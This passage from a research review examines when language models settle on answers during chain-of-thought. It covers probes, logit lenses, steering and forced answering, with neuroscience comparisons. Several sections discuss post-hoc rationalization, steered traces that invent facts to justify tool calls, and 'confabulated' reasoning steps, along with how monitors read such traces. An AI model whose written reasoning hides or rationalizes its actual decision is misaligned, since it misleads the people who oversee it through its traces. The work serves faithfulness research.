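U and norm are the model's own output steps, as in the logit lens. J is the same for every activation from a given layer, so the lens has very little capacity to compute a sum itself. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five while the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

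The lens assigns its words to one position, but because it averages over later positions, it doesn't show when the model will use them. A high score for "C" at token 14 would mean that activations like this one tend to make the model write "C" now or later, which could be true even if the model is about to reject C. The basic lens also covers only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss a time such as 16:15 if the model splits it into pieces. Its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

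Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of the positions used to compute J add a lot of noise to the average. Their version of the lens groups similar activations, computes a separate J for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than the original lens. So if the original lens first shows a value at token 14, the model may already have had it at token 8, where the lens was too noisy to detect it.

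## Has the belief formed before the trace begins?

A model reads the whole question before it writes the first word of its trace, so it could already favour an answer by then. Boppana and colleagues could often read DeepSeek-R1's answer from the start of a trace, while Han and colleagues, probing before the trace, found no sign of the answer on their puzzles or on MMLU. Three other studies look at this more closely, two by reading activations and one by forcing answers. In each case, the model may have settled on its answer before the trace or only been leaning towards it.

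### A leaning and a decision

Suppose we sample 100 traces from a model, all starting after the last token of the train question. If 60 of them end on C, the model was only leaning towards C before it began. If all 100 do, it makes more sense to say it had already decided. But the model might still drop C as soon as its trace contained a good reason for B, and we wouldn't find this out if it never wrote such a reason itself.

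An answer can therefore be settled in two senses. It is predictable if the model's own reasoning rarely changes it, and resistant if reasoning against it would rarely change it. An answer can count as decided without being completely resistant, since a model that ignored every correction would be a poor reasoner.

A probe's score before the trace is evidence of how predictable the model's answer is. The activation at the last token of the prompt is the same in every run, so the probe can make only one prediction per question. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 80% of runs on half the questions and in 20% of runs on the rest. A probe that perfectly identifies which half each question belongs to will have an AUC of only 0.80. If the figures are 95% and 5%, the AUC rises to 0.95. An AUC very close to 1 therefore means that the model's reasoning rarely changes the answer, but it doesn't show whether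 contrary reasoning could change it.

### Reading the last token of the prompt

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models: two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from the Qwen 2.5 family. These models can reason step by step when asked, but their developers didn't train them specifically to reason at length. The four tasks had yes-or-no answers:

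- **Anachronisms:** does a sentence contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
- **Social Chemistry:** is an action socially acceptable?
- **Sports Understanding:** is a statement about an athlete plausible?
- **Logical Deduction:** does a conclusion about, say, the order of three books follow from the clues?

Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe read the activation at the final colon. To build it, the researchers subtracted one average activation from another, using 500 training questions per task:

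> w = average before traces that end in "yes" − average before traces that end in "no"

The score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between its activation and w, so it rises as the two directions get closer. The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and which was option B, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

They also replaced the reasoning in 50 correct replies per model and task, either with an ellipsis or with a slightly altered version that implied the wrong answer. They recorded how often the model's answer changed. The ranges below cover the five models.

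| Task | Probe's AUC | Changed after an ellipsis | Changed after misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social Chemistry | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The probes were predicting the model's own answer rather than just detecting the correct one. On Anachronisms, the smallest Qwen model was right only 67% of the time, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988, so the probe must have predicted most of the mistakes too.

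On Anachronisms, the probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, and removing the reasoning changed few of them, but misleading reasoning changed more than half for every model. Cox and colleagues say the model forms such an answer early but holds it "defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can change it. Social Chemistry comes closer to a settled decision, one that is both predictable and resistant to change.

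The probes did worst on Logical Deduction. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out these answers during the trace, since written reasoning improved accuracy most on this task. Some of their results don't fit that explanation well. The larger Gemma model gained the most accuracy from reasoning, from 65.4% to 89.6%, but it also had the best probe on this task. The smaller Gemma model gained nothing from reasoning and had the worst probe. And if the models needed the trace to reach an answer, replacing it with an ellipsis should have changed far more than 20% of their answers. The models may have worked out the answer directly from the question after reading the ellipsis, or represented it before the trace in a form the probe missed. A model that says "yes" to nearly everything would also rarely change its answer.

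### Steering along the probe's direction

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's activations, a technique called steering. They steered the model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. For comparison, they also steered it by the same amount in random directions orthogonal to w.

This baseline matters because strong enough steering in any direction can stop a model from reasoning properly. The model may then guess, which changes about half of all yes-or-no answers, and the baseline did level off at around 50%. Steering along w often changed the answer, and did so more often than the baseline for every model and task. The gap was widest for the larger models, mainly because steering in random directions affected them less. Most of the tests ended early because strong steering produced too many replies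 with no readable answer.

When steering led to a wrong answer, the written reasoning could fail in two ways. In a confabulation, the model states something false that supports its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In a non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the replies. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as both. Replies with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the changed answers probably came from damaged reasoning.

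Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment is evidence against the explanation that steering changes the answer by changing the reasoning. However, they steered every token after the prompt, including those in the final answer. They accept that this may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no", and propose a test that stops steering before the answer.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers never changed the activation that the probe read. They found w in activations from before the trace but steered only later tokens. The experiment is good evidence that this direction affects the answer while the model is writing, but it doesn't show that the model's state at the colon had already fixed the answer.

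Cox and colleagues also ran the tests on GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. The AUC was above 0.9 on Anachronisms but considerably lower than for the other models on the remaining tasks. Steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline, even on Anachronisms. They suggest that models of this kind may rely more on what they write in the trace, but it may also be that this form of steering doesn't work well on them.

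### Deciding whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues did find early signals in reasoning models, but for a choice of action: whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, probing nine positions from just before the trace to the first token after it, including points 5% and 75% of the way through. Probes at the position before the trace predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs.

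Some of this success could come from obvious features of the prompt. In one benchmark, When2Call, the list of available tools is sometimes empty. The other benchmark takes requests that match a tool from one collection and requests that don't from another, so a probe might learn to tell the two collections apart.

The AUC dropped about 5% of the way into the trace and was close to 1 again by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces some uncertainty. But the probe's task is also harder at 5%, because the token it uses there has no fixed role.

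The probes' predictions from before the trace matched those at its end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the model's leaning changed during the trace or the early probe was wrong about it. Where the leaning changed, it was not yet a settled belief.

The steering results also suggest that the trace matters. For each test, the researchers took 100 examples that they hadn't used to find the direction. This table gives the share of decisions that changed at the highest strength on When2Call:

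| Model | Steered towards a tool call | Steered away from a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with a trace | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, without a trace | 29% | 18% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with a trace | 21% | 11% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect isn't just general disruption. But if Qwen3-4B had fixed its decision before the trace, writing a trace shouldn't have made that decision so much easier to change. The trace gives steering many more tokens to act on, and the model then conditions on the text it generated while being steered.

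Esakkiraja and colleagues also had two language models compare the steered traces with the originals. The two judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered trace relied on invented facts, default values or user intentions. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. For example, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play the song, but the steered one set the volume to 100.

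The researchers interpret such traces as rationalizing a decision that steering had imposed. But steering could instead have made the model misread the request, and the model could then have reasoned from that misreading to a tool call. Both processes would produce much the same text, so the invented reasons don't show that the decision came first.

### Forcing an answer before the first sentence

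Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used forced answering to study when answers settle. They recorded one answer before any reasoning, A₀, and another after each sentence, A₁ to Aₙ. They then found the last change:

> t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ differs from Aᵢ₊₁, or −1 if the answer never changes

By this definition, a model has decided before the trace if t* is −1. The researchers also calculated a smoothed version, which counts a new answer only once it has lasted for several sentences. For Qwen3-4B, the share of traces in which the answer never changed varied greatly between tasks:

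| Task | Never changed | Never changed, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a list | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% |

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answers change on only 32% of questions. This average depends on the mix of tasks and appears to use smoothing. Weighting the tasks by their number of questions gives 31% with smoothing and 37% without it. Smoothing has a larger effect on the number of changes per trace than on the share of questions with a change. Multiple-choice traces averaged 3.59 changes before smoothing, although most had none. Those with any change averaged almost nine before smoothing and about two after it.

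An answer that never changes may reflect only a slight preference. On multiple-choice questions, the forced answer is whichever option has the highest probability, so an option at 30% can count the same as one at 99%. A model that slightly preferred C throughout would count as having decided on C before it began. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the answer never changed in 39.2% of traces, but accuracy was only 5.2%. So the model gave the same wrong answer from start to finish on at least 34% of the questions. It may have been convinced of some of these answers and guessing at others, but t* doesn't distinguish the two.

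The measure also records only whether the answer changed in the trace the model wrote. To find out whether the answer would have resisted change, Datta and colleagues would have needed to add contrary reasoning, as Cox and colleagues did.

### Predicting a button press from brain activity

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar result since 2008, when Soon, Brass and colleagues reported in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* that they could predict people's choices several seconds early. People in an fMRI scanner watched letters change every half-second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right hand, then reported which letter was on the screen when they decided. They usually reported deciding within a second of the press.

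Soon and colleagues ran a searchlight with a radius of three voxels at 13 time points around the press. Activity in frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted the choice from 7 seconds before the choice, with about 60% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. Because blood flow responds slowly, they estimated the lead at up to 10 seconds. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up with a higher-resolution scan, reached 57%. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013), which reviews this work, describes the accuracy as small but significant.

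Such a weak signal may not be a decision. An accuracy of 60% could mean that people had a slight bias towards one hand on every trial, or that they had made a firm choice on a fifth of the trials and none on the rest, since 20% × 100% + 80% × 50% = 60%. They might also have made a firm choice every time, with the scanner detecting it poorly. *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?* (Lages and Jaworska, 2012) suggests that people may have had fluctuating intentions to press left or right and reported a decision only when they acted. In a press release from the German science news service idw, the original researchers said they didn't know where the brain makes the final decision or whether a person can still reverse it.

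Jeay Bizot (2023) reports a conflicting result in a conference abstract. Electrical brain activity began to build up a second or more before spontaneous movements, but a classifier couldn't predict which movement people would choose until very close to the movement. Brain activity can therefore show that someone is preparing to move without revealing their choice. This doesn't refute the fMRI result, because the two methods detect different signals.

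### Earlier choices can predict later ones

Critics also pointed out that people are bad at choosing at random. Lages and Jaworska repeated the button task with 20 people and no scanner. For the 12 people whose choices were balanced enough to meet the original study's criterion, a classifier using only each person's previous press predicted the next press with 61.6% accuracy, about the same as the brain scans. Across everyone they could include, the accuracy was 55.4%, which wasn't significantly above chance.

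Balancing the number of left and right presses doesn't solve this problem. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) gives an example of ten choices between adding (A) and subtracting (S): S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S. A and S each appear five times, but guessing that each choice will differ from the one before is right in six of nine cases, or 65% overall if the first guess is a coin toss. A searchlight that detects a trace of the previous choice could therefore predict the next one without detecting any preparation for it.

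Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, tested this explanation. They accepted that the previous choice predicts the next one 62–64% of the time. But that link is weak, so the brain signal would have to reveal the previous choice very reliably to produce the observed accuracy. If the link is 63% and the signal reveals the previous choice with accuracy a, its accuracy on the next choice is

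> a × 0.63 + (1 − a) × 0.37

For this to equal 60%, a must be about 88%. When the researchers trained the classifier to decode the previous choice from the same activity, they found no significant information about it. This is good evidence that the early signal wasn't just left over from the last trial. It could still depend on earlier choices in a more complicated way, for example if people keep track of their own pattern. Lages and colleagues recommend analysing trials separately by previous choice, which would remove its direct effect.

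### Which objections apply to language models?

The concern about weak signals applies to some pre-trace results much more than others. If a decoder's scores for the two answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, its accuracy gives d′, the measure of signal strength from earlier, and d′ gives the AUC:

> AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

The 60% accuracy from frontopolar cortex is then equivalent to an AUC of about 0.64. The weakest of Cox and colleagues' probes is not much better, with an AUC of 0.688 on Logical Deduction, or about 64% accuracy. Their probe for the same model on Anachronisms had an AUC of 0.997, or about 97% accuracy, which is far too high to reflect only a slight bias.

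Researchers can also measure a language model's leaning without a probe, by running the same question many times and counting the answers. In experiments on people, they can't return a brain to its state 10 seconds before a button press and rerun the trial. Rerunning the question would help most on tasks such as Logical Deduction, where a low AUC could mean either that the model's answer varies between runs or that the probe missed a consistent answer. Researchers can test whether a prepared choice is still reversible by adding contrary reasoning to the trace, and the results on Anachronisms show that it often is.

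The objection about earlier choices mostly doesn't apply to these experiments, because the model has no memory of the previous question when it starts a new one. It would apply to an agent that makes dozens of tool calls in one session, since the model can read its earlier calls when choosing the next one. If the model tends to repeat itself, a probe could predict the next call by detecting the last one. To check for this, a researcher could adapt the test Lages and colleagues recommend for the brain data, and evaluate the probe separately on steps that follow a tool call and steps that don't.

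## Does a belief form at one step or gradually?

A model that hasn't settled on its answer before the trace might settle at a single sentence, or its leaning might build up over hundreds of tokens. Most published curves of decoding accuracy rise smoothly, but they average over many traces, and such an average can rise smoothly even if the belief forms abruptly in every trace.

Suppose a probe reads ten traces, each answering a four-option question. In each trace, its chance of being right jumps from 25% to 100% at one point, and the ten jumps fall in ten different tenths of the trace. After k of the jumps, the average accuracy is

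> 25% + 7.5% × k

The average therefore rises in a straight line and reaches 62.5% halfway, although no single trace is ever at 62.5%. The line would be the same if the probe's chance of being right climbed steadily from 25% to 100% in each of ten traces.

Counting correct predictions halfway through ten traces doesn't distinguish beliefs that jump at one step from beliefs that climb gradually, because the expected number correct is 6.25 in both cases. A well-calibrated probe will be 25% confident in five of the jumping traces and 100% confident in the other five, but 62.5% confident in all ten climbing traces. A researcher therefore has to look at the spread of confidence across individual traces.

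### The same dispute over single neurons

Neuroscientists have argued over whether neurons in the macaque lateral intraparietal area (LIP) change their firing rate gradually or in a single step during a decision. While a monkey decides which way a cloud of dots is moving, the average firing rate of many LIP neurons ramps up or down. The standard interpretation was that these neurons add up evidence until it reaches a threshold. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) pointed out that sudden steps at different times on different trials would produce the same average. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, they fitted a ramping model and a stepping model to the spikes from individual trials, and the stepping model was the better fit for about three-quarters of the choice-selective neurons.

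Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected in a published comment that this result relied on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that ramping explained other data better. Latimer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that stepping was the better statistical description of most of the neurons in their data.

Some of the disagreement came from the choice of ramping model. In *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking responses of LIP neurons during decision-making* (2019), Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues gave the ramping model a non-zero baseline and a more flexible link to the firing rate. The revised model accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model did. For many neurons, the fitted ramp was so erratic that it was hard to distinguish from a step.

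One neuron's spikes are a sparse and noisy record of a single trial. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded hundreds of LIP neurons at once and found a signal that drifted gradually and noisily on individual decisions. Language model researchers can record every activation in a single trace, so they have less reason to rely on averages.

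### Early on easy questions, later on hard ones

Boppana and colleagues compared their attention probe and forced answers with a monitor, a second language model that read the trace so far and named the option the first model seemed likely to choose, or answered "N/A". On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually together.

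To quantify this, they fitted a quadratic curve to each method's average accuracy, calculated the difference in slope between two methods in each twentieth of the trace, and averaged the differences.

| Model and comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe against monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer against monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe against monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
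| GPT-OSS, forced answer against monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

They read a value near zero as a sign of genuine reasoning, in which each stretch of text adds about as much to the probe's accuracy as to the monitor's. But the average slope of a curve depends only on where it starts and ends:

> average slope over the trace = final height − starting height

Unless the difference in slope changes sign along the way, it mainly measures how much the monitor catches up. Its catching up is good evidence that DeepSeek-R1's answers to easy questions are readable well before the text reveals them, but it doesn't show whether the answers to hard questions form suddenly.

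The quadratic smoothing would hide a jump in any case. If accuracy were 25% throughout the first half of every trace and 100% throughout the second half, the best-fitting quadratic would be a straight line from about 6% to 119%.

The timing also varies with model size. Probes could read the largest DeepSeek-R1 model's answers to MMLU-Redux early in the trace, while probe accuracy for the 7- to 32-billion-parameter versions stayed flat and rose late. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply in the second half. Smaller models may need more of the trace to reach an answer, although unstable training of some of these probes could also have delayed the rise.

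### Turning points in the text

If beliefs change at particular steps, phrases like "Wait" or "Oh, I see" might mark them. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label backtracking, realizations and reconsiderations as turning points. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, these were less than half as common when the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step, against 0.045). So turning points tend to appear in traces where the model is less certain.

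Within a trace, the timing was much less consistent. The researchers defined a probe shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability from one paragraph to the next, and looked for turning points in the following ten paragraphs. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in windows without one on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, turning points seemed to come before the shifts.

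These patterns changed substantially with the window and the size of shift, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that no simple local rule links shifts to turning points. Two models, two datasets, three kinds of turning point and two possible orders give 24 comparisons for each choice of settings, so a few would probably look strong by chance. A pooled probe can also register a change late, so a shift that follows a "Wait" doesn't show that the model wrote the word before its belief changed.

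### Jumps in forced answers

Scalena and colleagues looked at individual traces. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, the model's confidence in its forced answers clustered near either its confidence without a trace or its confidence after the full trace. Few values fell in between, as in the jumping traces of the earlier example.

The paper's commitment boundary is the sentence where confidence rises most. Every trace has one, so finding it isn't evidence of a jump. The size of that rise relative to the second largest is better evidence. In the median trace, it was 4.6 times as large. If confidence changed by independent random amounts over 30 sentences, the ratio would typically be about 1.3.

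Even so, evidence that builds up steadily can produce a jump in confidence. This can happen, for example, when a model is choosing between two answers and the log-odds of its final answer (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other answer's) rise by 4 with every sentence.

| Sentence | Log-odds | Confidence in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0.005% |
| 2 | −6 | 0.2% |
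| 3 | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 6 | 10 | 99.995% |

Confidence rises by 76 points at sentence 4 and by at most 12 points at any other sentence, a ratio of 6.5. It is also near 0% or 100% for most of the trace. Scalena and colleagues' rule places the model's commitment at sentence 4, although every sentence after the first moved the log-odds equally. If the same climb took 40 sentences, neighbouring rises near the middle would be almost equal. The ratio of 4.6 is therefore good evidence that confidence typically moves within a few sentences, but weaker evidence that one sentence is responsible.

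Forced answering can also make gradual progress look like a jump, because the model can finish a calculation after the cut. In the train example, the forced answer would switch to C as soon as the model could do the remaining steps without writing them out, rather than when it would have finished writing them.

Scalena and colleagues also trained attention probes to detect, from activations, when the model had reached its final answer. On MATH-500, the probes fired at exactly the right sentence in only 27% of traces for gpt-oss-20b, 15% for gemma-4-26B and 4% for Qwen3-14B. When they didn't fire early, the median delay was 9%, 30% and 19% of the trace, respectively. The probes are accurate enough to save tokens by stopping a trace early, but not to identify which sentence settled the answer.

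### Answers that become readable only at the end

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* tested 12 tasks with a small nonlinear decoder that reads one activation at a time. On tasks that require many explicit steps, the decoder could reliably read the answer only in the last one or two steps. In Parity, the digit-counting task mentioned earlier, the decoder's probability for the right answer stayed near 0.5 until the last count, when it jumped.

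The task makes a late jump likely. In a sample problem, the digit to be counted makes up 9 of the 14 digits, so whether the running total is odd or even reveals little about the final total until the last digit. A model that counts in order therefore has almost no basis for leaning toward an answer early. The work still builds up gradually, because each count depends on the one before, but information about which answer it will produce appears suddenly.

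In another task, Cycle, the evidence arrives more gradually. The model reads a list of links that form either one large loop or two loops of half the size, and has to say whether a path joins two points. Once the model has followed nearly half the links from one point without meeting the other, an ideal reasoner that started at 50% would put the chance of a path at about a third. But in the trace that the study plots, the decoder's probability stayed flat until the model had found a path or completed a loop. This is some evidence against the belief forming gradually, although the decoder may have been too weak to detect such a small change.

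Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a late onset for a different kind of decision. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. They trained linear probes to predict this decision from activations at four points in the trace:

| Point in the trace | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|
| 25%, 50% and 75% | 0.64–0.68 |
| End | 0.976 |

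A classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added little or nothing for three-quarters of the trace. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision "crystallizes late rather than emerging gradually".

The evidence that the belief forms late is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't form gradually. If many traces had reached a readable decision by the 75% point, even at different places, the average should have risen by then. But Mendi and Bent took no measurements between that point and the end, so the AUC could have jumped at the last token or climbed throughout the final quarter. They note that they sampled only four positions and 196 examples. With 30% of the examples held out, each test used about 59, too few to rule out a small earlier rise.

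The last measurement may also reflect the text. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at the end of a trace can recover what the model has just written. It may just as well be detecting the decision token the model is about to produce.

By contrast, the kind of help that the conversation needed, such as a factual correction or a definition, became harder to decode over the trace. A probe for it had a balanced accuracy of 0.506 before the trace and 0.335 at its end. Chance was 0.20, and probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29. So the model represented something relevant to the decision from the start. A probe trained only on "speak" or "stay silent" wouldn't show how the model got from that information to its choice.

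### When readers disagree about the same step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* whether the answer appears in the activations at the same time as in the text. They applied the logit lens at the end of each reasoning step in nine models on seven benchmarks. They counted a step as committed if the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and as stated if the correct answer had already appeared in the text. The two labels matched on 61.9% of steps on average.

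The labels also match when the answer is in neither place, so the method can score highly without finding any commitment. Because the lens tests only for the correct answer, it can't detect when a model commits to a wrong one.

Li and colleagues classed 58% of the mismatches as "confabulated steps", in which the model has supposedly settled on its answer and keeps writing. Their rule requires only that the two labels differ and that the lens's probability changes by less than 0.02. A step would also meet this rule if the correct answer had appeared in the text, perhaps as one option under discussion, while its probability under the lens stayed near zero.

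This happened with one of their models, Gemma 3 27B. It compresses its output scores, which kept the detectors for other kinds of mismatch from firing, so all 5,880 of its mismatches were labelled as confabulated steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge this artifact and show that the overall share is still 56.5% without that model. But the same ambiguity could affect other models less visibly, so the 58% isn't a reliable estimate of how much text follows commitment.

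They also compared the logit lens with two other methods. The tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer, gave the same yes-or-no result as the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model interpret it, agreed with the logit lens on only about 75%. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens didn't.

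Li and colleagues take this to mean that the logit lens is conservative, and a conservative method tends to date beliefs too late. If Patchscopes is right about those steps, some beliefs formed earlier than the logit lens suggests. But if Patchscopes computed some answers itself while interpreting the activations, its onsets are too early. The logit lens's near-perfect agreement with the tuned lens doesn't help decide between these explanations, because two similar methods can miss the same things.

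The method used to read the activations may also explain some of the conflicting results on MMLU. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* decoded single activations and found an early but coarse signal, less accurate than the model's own answers without a reasoning trace, while the attention probe on DeepSeek-R1 was accurate from the start. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

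### Thresholds, lapses and early alarms

Even with one reader, the definition of an onset can move it in either direction. Suppose that, before a belief forms, a probe has a 1% chance of passing the threshold at each token by accident. Over 100 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

> 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A rule that takes the first crossing as the onset will therefore often place it too early, even with a probe that is wrong only once in a hundred tokens. Requiring two crossings in a row would reduce the chance of this to about 1% if errors at neighbouring tokens were independent. They usually aren't, so the real improvement would be smaller.

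Scalena and colleagues use a rule of this kind to decide when to stop a trace. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first positive prediction saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full trace's accuracy. Waiting for five positive predictions in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

Rules that require the answer to stay readable, like the commitment rule in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, have the opposite bias and tend to date the belief too late. Suppose a reader has an independent 5% chance of failing at each of the 40 steps after the belief forms. The chance that it never fails is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. In the other 87% of traces, the rule would put the onset after the last failure, however early the belief formed. Reporting the first success too, as that study does, shows how much the result depends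 on the rule.

Varying the threshold is a useful check, but it has to show that the onset itself stays stable. When Li and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, the average match between activations and text changed by less than 0.003. That would happen if the lens's probability usually jumped from near zero to near one, but also if it almost never rose above 0.1, which would leave few onsets to date.

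### Step size and relative position

A study can't locate a belief's onset more precisely than the spacing of its samples allows. If a reader fails at the 75% mark of a 1,000-token trace and succeeds at the end, the onset could be at any of the last 250 tokens. Scalena and colleagues expect that testing within sentences as well as after them would move some boundaries earlier. Plotting the onset at the first success can place it up to one interval late, so it is more accurate to report the whole interval from the last failure to the first success.

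Relative positions add another difficulty, because they depend on how much the model writes after it settles. Suppose two models both settle on an answer at token 200. If one stops at token 300 and the other keeps checking its work until token 1,000, their onsets are at 67% and 20% of the trace.

This could explain some of the differences Scalena and colleagues found between models. The commitment boundary came after 13–23% of the trace for gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Gemma may reach its answers sooner, or it may write more afterwards. Counting the tokens before and after the boundary would help separate these explanations.

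Rescaling can also hide a regular pattern. If a model always settled 50 tokens before the end, the onset would be at 50% of a 100-token trace and 95% of a 1,000-token trace. Averaging by relative position would then spread the onsets over nearly half the plot. Aligning the traces by their last token would put the onsets at the same position.

Lining traces up by the onset is riskier. Suppose confidence rises gradually from 0 to 1 over 30 steps, by an average of 0.033 per step, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest rise in a typical trace will be about 0.24, seven times the average. Centring every trace on its largest rise and averaging them will therefore produce a sharp jump in the plot, even though the underlying rise was gradual. To avoid this, a researcher could locate the rise with one reader and plot the confidence of another whose errors are independent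 of the first's.

### How uncertain is an onset?

The average onset across traces can be known precisely while the onset in any one trace is very uncertain. If onsets are spread evenly over the trace, 1,000 traces are enough to estimate the average to within about two percentage points, but that average is almost no help in locating the onset in a new trace. A study should therefore report the spread of onsets as well as the error in their average.

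Repeated traces of one question aren't independent either. Scalena and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.3 to 4.9 for their ratio of 4.6, based on 3,119 traces. MATH-500 has 500 questions, so they used at least six traces per question on average. They found that traces of the same question tend to share intermediate guesses and reach them at similar points. If the interval treats every trace as independent, it is too narrow, in the worst case by a factor of about 2.5. Resampling whole questions, with all their traces, would account for this dependence.

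The probe also adds uncertainty, because retraining it on different questions or from a different random start may move the onset in the same trace. Researchers can measure this by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and threshold, and reporting how far each onset moves. If retraining shifts an onset by 80 tokens, there is little point in studying the words at one exact position.

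Researchers could also borrow the approach from the LIP dispute and fit a model of the rise to each trace. A simple version has the log-odds stay at a level a until token t₁, climb steadily to a level b at token t₂, and stay there:

> log-odds(t) = a + (b − a) × (t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁), for t between t₁ and t₂

A step is a ramp in which t₁ and t₂ are neighbouring tokens. Because the ramp includes the step as a special case, it will always fit the data at least as well, so the comparison has to use held-out measurements or penalize the extra parameter. The fit also estimates the width, t₂ − t₁, with a margin of error. A width of 3 ± 2 tokens would support a search for the step that settled the answer, but a width anywhere from 3 to 300 tokens would not show whether the belief formed at one step or gradually.

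## Can interventions show where a belief forms?

A decoder can read information from a model's activations that the model never uses. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B bracket-matching puzzles and trained linear probes to tell how many brackets were still open at each step. The probes were right 82.0% of the time, but the model solved none of the puzzles. To find out which positions an answer depends on, researchers have to intervene and see whether the answer changes.

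### What each intervention can establish

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping an activation | The state at a position, replaced with the state from another run | The state there is enough to change the later output |
| Removing a direction | One component of the state at a position | The later output depends on that component there |
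| Blocking attention | Later tokens' access to a position | Later tokens get something from there that they don't get elsewhere |
| Resampling | The text from a given sentence onwards | Writing that sentence changes which answers are likely |

A swap needs two runs. Suppose the model also solves the train problem with a journey of 75 minutes, and this second trace has "15" at token 11, "16:05" at token 15 and B as its answer. The researcher then reruns the original problem, replacing the activation at token 14 with the one from the second run. If the model now writes 16:05 and answers B, changing the activation at token 14 was enough to change the answer.

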